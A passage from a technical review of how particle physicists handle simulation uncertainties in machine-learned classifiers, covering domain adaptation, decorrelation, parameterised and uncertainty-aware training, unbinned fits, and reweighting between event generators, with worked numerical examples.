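- They switched off the simulated collisions of outgoing particles inside the struck nucleus in the training sample, and left them on in the test sample. The accuracy fell, and the adversary restored it.
- They trained on events in which the outgoing hadrons had a low combined mass and tested on those with a high one. The accuracy changed little.

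The network trained with the adversary did better than one trained on labeled events from the test simulation. Perdue and colleagues traced this to its larger number of training events. When they gave it 0.6 million labeled and 0.6 million unlabeled events, to match the total in ordinary training, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Some of the benefit of domain adaptation therefore came from the additional unlabeled events.

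These tests measure the classifier's power, meaning how often it is right, but not whether an uncertainty estimated from the same two simulations would still be large enough.

### When the estimate shrinks and the error does not

Ghosh and Nachman addressed that question directly by keeping a third simulation out of the training. In their first experiment, a classifier distinguishes jets produced by fast W bosons from ordinary jets. They simulated the shower and hadronisation with Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa in turn. The classifier has two hidden layers of 50 nodes and takes seven inputs: the jet's mass, its transverse momentum and five measures of whether it has two cores.

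They trained one version of the classifier on Pythia alone. They trained another on Pythia and Herwig, with an adversary trained to predict from the classifier's score which generator had produced the jet. The adversary received the jet's true class so that it could learn the differences between generators separately for W jets and ordinary jets. It had five hidden layers because the generators differ less than the classes do. As a check, they trained on both generators with the adversary switched off. This version performed as well as the Pythia version, so any change came from the adversary and not from the additional sample.

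With the adversary, the difference in background rejection between Pythia and Herwig at a W efficiency of 10% fell from roughly 40% to about 20%, but background rejection itself also fell. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa, another plausible simulation, stayed nearly the same. A physicist who had only Pythia and Herwig would have halved the two-point uncertainty without seeing that the difference from Sherpa remained.

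The second experiment used an uncertainty that varies continuously. The classifier separated single top quarks, the signal, from W bosons with jets, the background, using 12 quantities per event. Ghosh and Nachman simulated the signal only at leading order so that a next-to-leading-order simulation could show the size of the missing terms. They reweighted each signal event to factorisation scales between half and twice the standard value, and the adversary was trained to infer the scale from the classifier's score for signal events.

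The ordinary classifier had a background rejection of about 75 at a signal efficiency of 10%, and about 15% lower when the signal came from the next-to-leading-order simulation. Training with the adversary reduced the sensitivity to the scale, and the uncertainty a physicist would derive from it, by a factor of two or more. It also reduced the rejection by about half. The difference between the leading-order and next-to-leading-order results was as large as before, or larger.

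A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier reads two features with unit variance, and signal events centre on (2, 2). Generator A centres the background on (0, 0), generator B on (0.3, 0) and nature on (0.1, 0.2). The ordinary score is the sum of the features divided by √2. Making the score independent of the difference between A and B means using only the second feature. With a threshold of 2 on the score, the results are:

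| Score | Signal efficiency | Background, A | Background, B | Background, nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 80% | 2.28% | 3.69% | 3.69% |
| Second feature only | 50% | 2.28% | 2.28% | 3.59% |

When the classifier uses both features, the generators differ by 1.41 percentage points, which in this case exactly covers the error of generator A. When it uses only the second feature, the estimated uncertainty is zero, but the actual error is 1.31 points. The classifier also loses more than a third of its signal.

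Ghosh and Nachman conclude that decorrelating against a theory uncertainty can remove the only means of estimating it. Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because nature may differ from all three generators. Their experiments use small networks and only the adversarial method, but the argument applies to any training method that removes the difference physicists use to estimate the uncertainty. It also applies to resilience as Gambhir and colleagues measure it, since training on both Pythia and Herwig could shrink the difference between the classifier's AUCs on the two without bringing its behaviour in simulation closer to its behaviour in nature.

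Removing a classifier's dependence on the choice of generator also reduces its real error if the generators differ from each other in the same way that they both differ from nature. A physicist cannot tell from the two simulated samples alone whether this is so.

### Adapting to recorded collisions

Using recorded collisions as the second domain answers part of this objection, because the adversary then acts on the actual difference between simulation and data. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation*, did this for DeepTau, a network that recognises tau leptons decaying to hadrons. With the earlier version, trained only on simulation, simulated and recorded events disagreed most at high scores, where analyses select their events. CMS did not want to drop the badly simulated inputs, because they were important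 for classification. The errors were also hard to correct one by one, because they involved many inputs together.

CMS first trained the classifier on about 100 million simulated candidates. It then continued training with a domain head and a second sample of simulated and recorded events in which a Z boson decays to two taus, one of which decays to a muon. About 76% of the candidates in this sample were genuine taus, according to simulation. The reversed gradient had ten times the weight of the classification gradient.

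In the highest-scoring bin, the difference between simulation and the 2018 data fell from 17.4% to 0.9%. Close agreement is expected because the adversary trained on those data. The 2022 data are a better test because CMS recorded them at a higher collision energy and with more pileup. Agreement with the 2022 data also improved, but differences remained. The new version was slightly worse at rejecting electrons at high momentum and low efficiency, which CMS attributes to the adaptation.

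CMS still measures scale factors for the new version. Domain adaptation brings them closer to 1 and improves the shape of the score distribution, which a single scale factor can't correct. The uncertainty on the efficiency comes from the scale-factor measurement, not from the difference that the training removed, so Ghosh and Nachman's objection is much weaker here.

Agreement between the domains still does not guarantee correct efficiencies, because the adversary is trained on a mixture of classes. Suppose half the events in a control region are signal. The simulation predicts efficiencies of 50% for signal and 10% for background, but the real values are 45% and 15%. Then 30% of all events pass in both simulation and data, so the domain head cannot detect a difference at that threshold even though both simulated efficiencies are wrong.

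The opposite problem arises if the simulation describes each class perfectly but mixes them in the wrong proportion. If signal makes up 50% of the simulated sample and 90% of the recorded one, an obvious signal event is 1.8 times as common in the recorded sample, and an obvious background event only 0.2 times as common. The domain head can then best distinguish the samples by separating signal from background, as in classification without labels. Gradient reversal would remove this information, which the classifier needs, from the shared body.

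The size of this harm depends on the proportions. Clavijo and colleagues found that changing the signal fraction in one domain by a factor of two, from 5%, biased the AUC by 1.4%. They tried to correct the mixture with labels predicted by the network itself, but these labels were so unreliable that the benefit of the adaptation disappeared.

The same question is open for a recent application to the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a cosmic-ray detector on the International Space Station. Sulphur nuclei can break up inside the detector and look like the rarer phosphorus nuclei. Liu, Formato and Waqas (2026), in *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression in AMS Heavy Nuclei*, used domain adaptation to train a classifier to tell the two apart. They removed inputs that the simulation described badly and matched the momentum spectra, then trained on 100,000 simulated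 events of each kind and 160,000 recorded events. The classifier was right for about 80% of simulated events, and the domain head reached an AUC of only 0.515 on its own training events.

The simulated sample had equal numbers of phosphorus and sulphur events, but the recorded sample was mostly phosphorus. Liu and colleagues warn that the adversary may therefore have suppressed some useful information, and they have not yet measured how much the result depends on the mixture.

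### Uncertainties that physicists can decorrelate safely

Ghosh and Nachman accept decorrelation where physicists can split an uncertainty into basic components, each with a clear statistical meaning. The energy calibration of a detector comes close to this, because physicists measure it with a known standard deviation, and shifting the energies by that amount covers the likely error. If the classifier's score does not change with the shift, the uncertainty on the result really is smaller. Even then, when separation depends strongly on the uncertain quantity, as with the tau momentum, it can be better to keep the dependence and fit the quantity to the data.

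Theory uncertainties rarely meet this condition. Physicists often write a prediction as f + θ Δf, where Δf is the change under a scale variation and θ is 0 ± 1, and treat θ like a calibration constant. Tackmann's objection that the scale has no true value also applies to θ. According to *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of α_s from Drell-Yan* (2025), correct correlations across a spectrum require independent components of the uncertainty, each with one well-defined source. Listing such components is at least conceivable for the missing terms of a QCD calculation.

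For parton showers and hadronisation, nobody has a set of variations that covers every possible error in the simulation. Even when physicists vary the two separately, as ATLAS did for its top taggers, each variation only compares two models. A classifier trained to ignore both variations could still be sensitive to an error that appears in neither comparison.

Decorrelating a classifier from the jet mass has a different purpose and a firmer basis, because the detector measures the mass of every recorded jet. A search for a new particle often looks for a bump in the mass spectrum and estimates the background from the sidebands, the regions on either side. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 background jets are in the signal region and the classifier accepts 1% at every mass. Then 900 jets pass in the sidebands, and scaling by the known ratio of 10,000 to 90,000 correctly predicts 100 in the signal region.

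Now suppose the classifier has learned the mass and accepts 3% of the background in the signal region. The sidebands still predict 100 jets, but 300 pass, and the 200 extra jets look like a new particle. Kasieczka and Shih note that the classifier's output doesn't have to be completely independent of mass. The background only has to stay smooth in mass after the selection, and independence is one way to guarantee that.

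Physicists can check whether a classifier ignores mass by comparing the mass distribution before and after the selection. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026) does this for a tagger of Higgs bosons that decay to two W bosons, and compares it with an older tagger trained with an adversary to ignore mass. As the selection became tighter, the mass distribution for the new tagger stayed the same within statistical uncertainties, except for some differences at the edges of the mass range. The paper suggests training on a wider range of masses to reduce these differences.

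## Keeping simulation uncertainties in the training and the fit

Decorrelation discards information that depends on an uncertain quantity, and it does not protect against variations absent from the training. Physicists can instead give the classifier the value of the uncertain quantity as an input during training, then determine that value from the recorded data in the final fit.

### The uncertain quantity as an input

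Keeping a quantity in the training is simplest when the detector measures it in every event. The amount of pileup, for example, hardly separates signal from background on its own, but it indicates how blurred the other measurements are. Nachman points out that a network given the amount of pileup can therefore make better use of its other inputs.

A nuisance parameter such as the energy scale of the calorimeter has one unknown value for the whole dataset. In simulation physicists choose the value, so Ghosh and colleagues add it to the inputs. They simulate events at many values of the nuisance parameter z and train the network on each event x together with its z. The score becomes

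s(x, z) = p_S(x|z) / [p_S(x|z) + p_B(x|z)],

as long as signal and background have the same distribution of z in the training sample. Otherwise z itself would help to reveal the label. Physicists call this a parameterised classifier. It is in effect a family of classifiers, each the best possible one for its own z.

Nobody knows z for the recorded events, so the fit tries many values and recomputes all the scores for each. Let μ be the signal strength, the true signal rate divided by the predicted one. For each z, the fit compares the recorded count N_j(z) in every bin j of the score histogram with the simulated signal s_j(z) and background b_j(z), and minimises

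−log L(μ, z) = Σ_j [μ s_j + b_j − N_j log(μ s_j + b_j) + log N_j!] + (z − z₀)²/(2σ_z²).

The last term penalises values of z that are far from its expected value z₀ relative to its prior uncertainty σ_z. To find the uncertainty on μ, the physicist profiles over z, fixing μ at a series of values and minimising over z at each one. In an ordinary fit the term log N_j! is constant and can be left out, but here the recorded counts change with z, so Ghosh and colleagues keep it.

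Suppose each event has two features with unit variance. Signal events centre on (2, 0) and background events on (0, z), where z is an unknown shift. The log-likelihood ratio is 2x₁ − z x₂ plus a constant, so the best boundary tilts as z changes. The table shows how much background passes each of three boundaries that accept half of the signal.

| Boundary | Best for | Background accepted if z = −1 | If z = 0 | If z = 1 |
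|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ > 4 | z = −1 | 1.27% | 3.68% | 8.98% |
| x₁ > 2 | z = 0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| 2x₁ − x₂ > 4 | z = 1 | 8.98% | 3.68% | 1.27% |

A classifier decorrelated from z would use the middle boundary, which gives the same result for every shift.

Now suppose the data contain 100 signal and 10,000 background events and the true shift is 1. The events with x₁ below 0 form a control region of about 5,000 background events and two signal events. Their mean x₂ is close to 1, with a random scatter of 0.014, so including them in the fit rules out z = −1 and z = 0 and selects the third boundary. About 50 signal and 127 background events pass, giving a measurement of 100 ± 27. The middle boundary would give 100 ± 33 and would need 1.6 times as much data for the same precision. The remaining uncertainty on z changes the expected background by only about two events.

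The control region is essential in this example because the score for z = 0 depends only on x₁, whose distribution does not depend on the shift. A histogram of that score would agree with the data even though z = 0 is wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues found a related ambiguity in their unknown-angle example, described earlier. With the classifier built for 45 degrees and data generated at 90 degrees, the fit excluded 45 degrees but gave 0 and 90 degrees equal likelihood. A parameterised classifier, unlike the fixed one, kept its full AUC at both angles. A classifier completely independent of the angle would have had no separating power.

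### Training on the uncertainty of the result

A parameterised classifier still trains on cross-entropy, which rewards separation between classes. The physicist wants the smallest uncertainty on μ, and the two aims can conflict. For a single count with s signal events, λ events in total and a background that shifts by δ when a nuisance parameter moves by one standard deviation, the uncertainty on μ is √(λ + δ²)/s. Compare two selections:

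| Selection | Signal | Background | Shift δ | Statistical uncertainty on μ | Total uncertainty on μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 350 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| B | 40 | 360 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Selection A separates the classes better, but selection B gives the better measurement.

INFERNO, published by De Castro and Dorigo in 2019, was one of the first methods to train directly on the total uncertainty. Like the histogram penalty of Wunsch and colleagues, it replaces the bin counts, which have no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation. Wunsch and colleagues later proposed keeping the real counts and altering only the gradient. In *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* (2025), the CMS Collaboration adapted this method and applied it to a realistic analysis. The CMS training has four steps.

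1. Train with cross-entropy first. Without this, events tend to collapse into a few bins.
2. Fill the histogram of scores with ordinary counts and write down the likelihood, including every nuisance parameter and the changes it causes in each bin.
3. Compute the matrix F of expected second derivatives of −log L with respect to μ and all the nuisance parameters. The loss is the expected uncertainty on μ, Δμ = √[(F⁻¹)_μμ].
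4. When updating the weights, replace the missing gradient of each count with a straight line that is zero at the centre of the bin and cut off at its edges. Events near an edge get the strongest push and can move into the next bin.

CMS tested the method on its model of Higgs bosons decaying to two tau leptons in the 2017 data, using events in which one tau decays to an electron and the other to hadrons. The network had 14 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 nodes. More than 80% of the expected background came at least partly from recorded events, which makes this an easier case than an analysis that relies on simulation throughout. CMS kept 86 of the 224 nuisance parameters, mainly those that change the shapes of distributions, because moving events between bins cannot reduce an uncertainty that scales every bin by the same factor.

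With one class for all signals and one for all backgrounds, the uncertainty on μ fell by 25%, from about 0.61 to about 0.46, although the statistical part rose slightly. The largest systematic uncertainty came from a correction to simulated Z bosons, and its effect fell by nearly 60%. These Z bosons have a visible mass close to that of the signal, and the retrained network relied less on visible mass.

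CMS then separated five backgrounds and two signals, Higgs bosons produced by gluon fusion and those produced by vector-boson fusion, in which quarks radiate W or Z bosons that merge. It had to add a constraint to the loss that preserves the separation reached in the first step, since the uncertainty alone does not depend on which output collects which class. The expected uncertainties, with the statistical part in brackets, were:

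| Signal strength | Cross-entropy training | Training on the uncertainty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Higgs bosons | +0.49 −0.47 (±0.30) | +0.42 −0.40 (±0.29) | 15% |
| Gluon fusion | +0.81 −0.77 (±0.38) | +0.71 −0.68 (+0.38 −0.37) | 12% |
| Vector-boson fusion | +0.85 −0.81 (+0.81 −0.78) | +0.73 −0.67 (+0.71 −0.66) | 16% |

The gain for gluon fusion comes from smaller systematic uncertainties, while the gain for vector-boson fusion comes mostly from a smaller statistical uncertainty. Cross-entropy had trained the network to separate all seven classes equally well, although the analysis measures only two of them. The new loss also corrected this mismatch. All these numbers come from an idealised dataset in which each count equals its expected value, so they are expected precisions, not results from recorded collisions.

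### Fits without bins

Histograms lose information because they treat events in the same bin as identical. In an unbinned fit, every event contributes its own probability, and networks estimate how that probability changes with each nuisance parameter. *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties* (Benato, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) develops such a fit for the FAIR Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge, a public competition to measure the rate of Higgs bosons decaying to taus in events simulated with Pythia and Delphes. Each event has 28 features. The most sensitive region contains about 226 signal events among 57,000 background events. Six nuisance parameters ν describe the energy scales of jets, taus and soft missing momentum, and the rates of the backgrounds.

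For each event x, the fit needs the ratio between the rate of such events at (μ, ν) and at the standard values (1, 0):

R(x|μ, ν) = μ g_H(x) S_H(x|ν) + Σ_p c_p(ν) g_p(x) S_p(x|ν).

Here g_H(x) is the fraction of events at x that are signal, and g_p(x) is the fraction from background p. An ordinary classifier supplies both. The factor c_p(ν) scales the total rate of background p, and S_p(x|ν) describes how shifting the energies changes the rate at x.

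To learn S, Benato and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish a shifted sample from the standard one. The best possible output is 1/(1 + S), so they write S for a single nuisance parameter as

S(x|ν) = exp[ν Δ₁(x) + ν² Δ₂(x)],

and train a network to supply the functions Δ₁ and Δ₂. With several nuisance parameters there are also mixed terms. If Δ₁ is 0.02 for some event and Δ₂ is negligible, a shift of two standard deviations makes such events exp(0.04) times as common, an increase of about 4%. The nuisance parameter is not an input to this network. It enters only through the formula, so the fit can vary it without running the network again.

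The fit then maximises

log L = −[N(μ, ν) − N(1, 0)] + Σ_i log R(x_i|μ, ν) − ½ Σ ν²,

where N is the expected total number of events and the sum over i runs over the observed ones. On idealised data, the uncertainty on μ was 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a binned fit based on the same classifier. The expected significance for excluding μ = 0 rose from 3.6 to 4.8 standard deviations. The jet energy scale shifted the signal strength by 11.5% in the binned fit and by 4% in the unbinned one.

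Errors in the classifier's output values bias a fit of this kind, so Benato and colleagues correct them with isotonic regression. This adjusts each output to match the true fraction of signal among simulated events with similar outputs. Without this step, the fitted signal strength was off by 0.3 to 0.4, about twice the stated uncertainty. After the correction, the stated intervals contained the true value as often as they should in 50,000 simulated experiments with randomly chosen nuisance parameters.

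*Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC* (Barrué, Benato and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to the density of gluons in the proton. The study uses ten million simulated top-quark pairs, with 16 measured quantities per event and nuisance parameters for the detector, the strong coupling and the scales of the QCD calculation. The uncertainty on the gluon density was between 0.3 and 0.7 times that of a binned fit, or about half on average. The binned fit used only two of the 16 quantities, so some of the gain comes from the extra inputs rather than from removing the bins. The unbinned fit with all the systematic uncertainties was about as precise as the binned fit with none.

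Both studies use only simulated data. Barrué and colleagues report that ATLAS has used an unbinned fit on recorded collisions to measure the width of the Higgs boson, with 30% better precision than a binned analysis of the same data.

### Checking the learned variations

If a network learns S wrongly, changing a nuisance parameter in the fit will move events incorrectly. Plots of single features may not reveal the error, so Barrué and colleagues check for it with the classifier two-sample test described earlier.

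1. Take a sample simulated with a nuisance parameter shifted, and multiply the weight of each event by 1/S. If S is right, this undoes the shift.
2. Train a new classifier to distinguish the reweighted sample from the standard one, and compute its AUC on events kept out of the training.
3. Repeat the test 1,000 times with the labels of the two samples shuffled, to see how far the AUC strays from 0.5 by chance.
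4. Run the test without the weights as well, to confirm that the classifier can detect the shift in the first place.

With both QCD scales doubled, the AUC was 0.5078 before reweighting and 0.5 after it. The first value is already close to 0.5 because doubling the scales mostly changes the total rate, which does not affect the AUC, and changes the shapes only slightly. For small shifts, the AUC's distance from 0.5 is proportional to the remaining difference in shape. A network that learned only half of the shape change would give an AUC of about 0.504, so the test can detect such a failure only if the AUCs of the shuffled samples scatter by less than about 0.004.

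The test compares one simulation with another, so a good result shows that the network has learned the listed variation correctly, but not whether nature differs from the simulation in that way.

### Errors outside the listed variations

All these methods assume that the true simulation error is some combination of the variations in the list. The two unbinned studies use short lists, and neither includes a change of parton shower or hadronisation model, the sources of the largest uncertainties for the ATLAS top taggers. Benato and colleagues drew the shifts in their 50,000 simulated experiments from the same list they used in training, so the experiments could not test this assumption.

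A fit can make matters worse by determining a badly chosen parameter very precisely. Take the earlier example in which generator A centres the background on (0, 0), generator B on (0.3, 0) and nature on (0.1, 0.2). The physicist describes the choice of generator with a parameter θ, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, and assigns it a prior uncertainty of 1. With 10,000 background events and a selection on the sum of both features, the results are:

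| | Predicted background | Uncertainty from θ | Actual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fit, θ = 0 ± 1 | 228 | 141 | 369 |
| After the fit, θ = 0.33 ± 0.03 | 269 | 4 | 369 |

Before the fit, the uncertainty covers the error. The mean of the first feature in the data then constrains θ to about a third, and the fit applies this constraint to the whole prediction. The prediction improves a little, but its uncertainty shrinks by a factor of more than 30. The remaining error of 100 events is six times the random scatter of the background and would look like a signal. It remains because θ can only move the background along the line from A to B, and the true background lies off that line.

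A plot of the second feature would reveal the error in this example, but with 28 features the error could lie in a relation that no plot shows. One warning sign is a nuisance parameter that the fit determines much better than any dedicated measurement could. The unbinned fit of Benato and colleagues reduced the uncertainty on the jet energy scale to 4.5% of its prior size, compared with 9.5% for the binned fit. They note that the challenge has looser priors than a real experiment, which calibrates its jets separately. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a direct check: profiling over the signal strength instead of the nuisance parameter, and seeing how tightly the data constrain the nuisance parameter.

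The CMS Collaboration describes a further risk of training on the uncertainty. The simulation may describe some feature badly while a variation with a different cause happens to be large enough to cover the discrepancy. The training then favours regions where that variation is small, but the discrepancy may remain there with too little uncertainty to cover it. Random noise in the variations also causes problems. If a variation is estimated from a small alternative sample, the training adjusts the classifier to avoid fluctuations that have no physical meaning, and the results vary more from one training to the next.

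Physicists can lessen the danger by splitting a broad uncertainty into parts that the fit adjusts separately. The uncertainty on the jet energy scale combines several effects, so Barrué and colleagues gave it six independent parameters, one for each range of angles to the beam. Data from one range then cannot reduce the uncertainty in another. They call the division ad hoc, and it would not help with an error that none of the six parameters describes.

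## Reweighting simulated events to match another sample

The methods in the last two sections change the classifier or the fit. Physicists can instead correct the simulated sample by giving each event a weight, so that the weighted sample resembles a more trusted one, such as a more accurate simulation or recorded data. The classifier can stay the same, because the weights correct its predicted efficiencies. Retraining it on the weighted events can also recover some of the power it lost by training on the uncorrected ones.

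### A weight from a classifier

Let a(x) and b(x) be the probability densities of events in samples A and B. Weighting each event in A by w(x) = b(x)/a(x) makes the distribution of A match that of B. For one or two features, this ratio can be estimated by dividing the normalized histogram of B by that of A, but with 20 bins per feature, two features need 400 cells and eight need about 26 billion. *Reweighting simulated events using machine-learning techniques in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) says that histograms handle no more than two features in practice.

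A classifier supplies the ratio without bins. Physicists train it to tell the two samples apart, with an output p that is near 1 for events of sample B. As with signal and background, cross-entropy training on samples of equal size leads to p = b/(a + b), so the weight is

w = b/a = p/(1 − p).

An output of 0.6 means that 60 of every 100 events at that x come from B and 40 from A, so each A event there gets a weight of 60/40 = 1.5. If the samples differ in size, the physicist also multiplies the weight by N_A/N_B, where N_A and N_B are the numbers of events in A and B. If B is half as large as A, the weight becomes 1.5 × 2 = 3.

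In the earlier one-feature example, the simulated background follows N(−1, 1) and the real background follows N(−0.8, 1). Weighting each simulated background event by exp(0.2x + 0.18) raises the predicted background efficiency at a threshold of 1 from 2.28% to the true value, 3.59%, which removes the false excess.

The method also saves computing time. Detector simulation and reconstruction take more than 75% of the processor time that CMS spends on producing simulated events. The CMS Collaboration computes weights from the generated particles, before any detector effects, so only the main sample needs detector simulation. The method can be applied to h_damp, a setting of the generator Powheg that controls energetic radiation in top-pair events and changes some rates by up to 10%. CMS normally simulates two alternative values of h_damp, each with less than half as many events as the main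 sample. In one CMS measurement of the top-quark mass parameter, the limited size of such alternative samples was the largest source of uncertainty. With weights, CMS can use all the events in the main sample to model the alternatives.

### Where the weights fail

Reweighting sample A to match sample B cannot add events in regions where A has none. If 5% of sample B lies in such regions, the correct weights average 0.95 over sample A instead of 1. Rescaling them to an average of 1 hides the problem by spreading the missing 5% over events in the regions that A does fill.

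Poor overlap between samples A and B reduces the effective number of events even when no region is completely empty. If A follows N(0, 1) and B follows N(d, 1), reweighting one to match the other reduces the effective number of events to a fraction exp(−d²) of the original. For a sample of 10,000 events, this leaves about 3,700 for d = 1, 180 for d = 2, and one for d = 3.

Reweighting can leave errors in features that the network never received. If the network receives x but not y, the weighted sample has the density b(x) a(y|x), so the distribution of x is right, but y still varies with x as it does in sample A. In the earlier two-feature example, the simulated background centres on (0, 0) and the real one on (0.1, 0.2). With weights based on the first feature alone, a plot of that feature would show perfect agreement, but the predicted background efficiency would rise only from 2.28% to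 2.69%, while the real value is 3.69%.

### Herwig jets reweighted to Pythia

In *Reweighting and Analysing Event Generator Systematics by Neural Networks on High-Level Features* (2025), Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri tested whether a few physical quantities are enough to reweight Herwig jets to match Pythia jets. They simulated top jets and ordinary jets with transverse momenta between 500 and 600 GeV and masses between 150 and 200 GeV, passed them through Delphes, and merged particles closer together than about 0.1 in angle. They had roughly 400,000 to 500,000 jets of each type from each generator.

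They computed the weights separately with two networks. The Particle Transformer takes the merged particles directly as input. The other, called the Analysis Model, takes physical quantities, including the energy shared between pairs of particles at a given separation, the number of particles and the area they cover, and the properties of smaller jets inside the jet.

As a test, they trained another Particle Transformer on simulated Pythia jets to separate top jets from ordinary jets, then compared its scores on Pythia jets and weighted Herwig jets. Before weighting, its background rejection at 50% signal efficiency was 90.5 on Pythia and 71.7 on Herwig.

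The Analysis Model gave steadier weights. Their average differed from 1 by less than 0.5%, while the Particle Transformer's average differed by up to 3.8% and varied by two to three percentage points between trainings. Furuichi and colleagues corrected this by dividing all weights by their average.

For ordinary jets, both sets of weights brought the Herwig scores into agreement with Pythia. The table shows the remaining difference between the numbers of weighted Herwig jets and Pythia jets in two score ranges. The first four rows use different parts of the Analysis Model's inputs.

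| Inputs used to compute the weights | Scores below 0.05 | Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Number and geometry of particles above about 4 GeV | −6.7% | +10.0% |
| Number and geometry including softer particles | −2.7% | +3.6% |
| Energy correlations and smaller jets | −2.5% | +2.7% |
| All the physical quantities | −0.7% | +0.3% |
| Particle Transformer, merged particles | +1.0% | −1.6% |

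The comparison leaves out scores above 0.7, where too few ordinary jets remained, although a tight selection would accept only jets in that range.

Top jets were harder to reweight. The weighted Herwig sample differed from Pythia by only 1–2% at scores above 0.95, but at scores near 0, where top jets look like ordinary ones, a difference of about 10% remained for the Particle Transformer and about 20% for the Analysis Model. The difference at low scores has little effect on the efficiency of a typical selection, since few top jets score that low. If 5% of them do, an error of 20% in their number changes the signal efficiency by one percentage point.

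Furuichi and colleagues attribute the failure to two causes. Pythia and Herwig overlap poorly for these jets, so the weights vary widely and the networks would need larger training samples. The Analysis Model also lacks information about energetic particles that lie very close together. They found this gap by checking six quantities that were not among the model's inputs, which is a useful test for any reweighting. For one of them, the remaining mismatch was almost three times as large for the Analysis Model as for the Particle Transformer.

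The agreement for ordinary jets holds only at this level of detail. The merging removes most of the detail in fine-grained tracks, and adding those tracks more than doubled a network's sensitivity to the generator in the comparison by Sahu and Ghosh described earlier.

### Which features separate the generators

A network that distinguishes two generators also shows where they disagree. In the study by Furuichi and colleagues, soft particles mattered for ordinary jets, while energy correlations and smaller jets accounted for nearly all of the Analysis Model's improvement for top jets. Such differences may not show up in averages. Top jets contained an average of 35.7 merged particles in Pythia and 35.9 in Herwig, but Herwig produced 25% more top jets with 70 merged particles than Pythia did, and 38% fewer ordinary jets with that number.

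*Functional anatomy of Pythia—Herwig differences with Kolmogorov—Arnold networks* (Chattopadhyay, August 2026) examined at which stage of the simulation the differences between Pythia and Herwig arise. Both generators started from the same hard scatterings, which produce two jets, and ran in three configurations: parton shower only, shower and hadronisation, and the full simulation with additional parton collisions. Of 175,000 hard scatterings, 11,086 passed the selection in all six samples. Each event had eight inputs, four for each of the two leading jets: the number of particles, the mass, and two shape measures, which describe how unevenly the particles share the momentum and how widely they spread around the jet axis.

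A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns curves, whereas an ordinary network learns numbers that multiply its inputs and passes the results through fixed curves. In the simplest version, each input has one curve f_i, and the network adds them:

log w(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₈(x₈).

The weight that makes the Pythia sample match the Herwig sample is then a product of eight factors, which physicists can plot one by one. A deeper version that can combine inputs separated the generators only slightly better, with an AUC at most 0.014 higher.

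Chattopadhyay used Shapley values to divide the separating power among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the rise in AUC from adding it, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The values come from separate fits, so they do not add up exactly to the AUC in the first column.

| Simulation | AUC, Pythia against Herwig | Share from particle number | Share from mass | Share from shape |
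|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower only | 0.979 | 0.405 | −0.001 | 0.075 |
| Shower and hadronisation | 0.593 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Full simulation | 0.606 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.055 |

After the shower alone, the generators are almost perfectly distinguishable, mainly because Herwig jets contain fewer partons. Detectors do not record partons, so this difference is not observable, and the number of partons may depend on where each program stops its shower. Hadronisation removes most of the difference. In the full simulation, shape contributes most to what remains, followed by particle number. The AUC of 0.606 applies only to these eight inputs, and a network given every particle might find larger differences.

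The mass factors at the shower stage show how weights can fail. For the leading jet, two of 8,833 events carried half of the total weight, and for the second jet a single event did, so the effective sample sizes were about four and one. When Chattopadhyay removed the five most influential events and retrained, the large leading-jet weights moved to the next events in the tail. Five separately trained networks may agree on such a curve, but their agreement does not make it usable.

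Chattopadhyay also attached the shower-stage weights to the same hard scatterings in the later stages. The weights based on the number of partons in the leading jet lowered the AUC on held-out events from 0.594 to 0.525 after hadronisation and from 0.617 to 0.562 in the full simulation. The shape weights had no such effect. These results are hard to interpret because the later stages need not repeat the same shower. If they do not repeat it, the weights can only change the mix of hard scatterings, which was already identical in the two generators. The classifier used to measure the AUC was also not retrained on the weighted events, so it could miss differences the weights introduced.

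### Correcting jets with recorded data

In principle, physicists could train a network to tell simulated from recorded events and use its output to reweight the simulation. But recorded samples mix several classes, often in different proportions from the simulation, and the weights would also reflect that difference. In the earlier domain-adaptation example, with 50% signal in the simulated sample and 90% in the recorded one, obvious signal events would get a weight of 1.8 and obvious background events 0.2. Applying these weights to simulated signal alone would give its most typical jets too much weight and make the predicted efficiency too high.

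The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets*, avoids this by correcting the radiation from individual quarks. The method applies to jets with several dense cores, or prongs, each from one quark. CMS can use W and Z bosons to measure tagging efficiencies for two prongs and top quarks for three, but no known process produces enough jets with four or more. Some hypothetical particles would produce such jets.

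The correction uses the Lund jet plane, the map of a jet's emissions by angle and relative transverse momentum described earlier, in which each splitting of a parton is one entry. CMS derived the correction from W jets in top-pair events recorded between 2016 and 2018:

1. Select events in which one top quark decays to a muon and the other gives a wide jet with a mass between 70 and 110 GeV, close to that of the W boson.
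2. Divide each jet into two prongs and follow the harder branch of each prong through its successive splittings.
3. Fill the map separately for six ranges of prong momentum, in recorded and simulated events. Subtract the simulated background from the recorded map.
4. Divide both maps by the number of prongs, then divide the recorded map by the simulated one. Limit each ratio to between 0.2 and 5.

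To correct a simulated jet that contains N quarks, CMS divides it into N prongs and weights it by the product of the ratios for all the splittings in the prongs that match a quark. If one prong of a W jet has splittings with ratios 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, and the other has 0.8 and 1.1, the weight is 1.19 × 0.88 = 1.05. CMS then divides all weights by their average.

If the splittings were independent, this product would be the exact likelihood ratio, apart from a factor that is the same for all prongs of equal momentum. The method thus uses many low-dimensional ratios instead of one high-dimensional ratio, but it cannot correct how one splitting depends on another. It also assumes that a quark radiates in the same way in a W jet as in a jet with six prongs.

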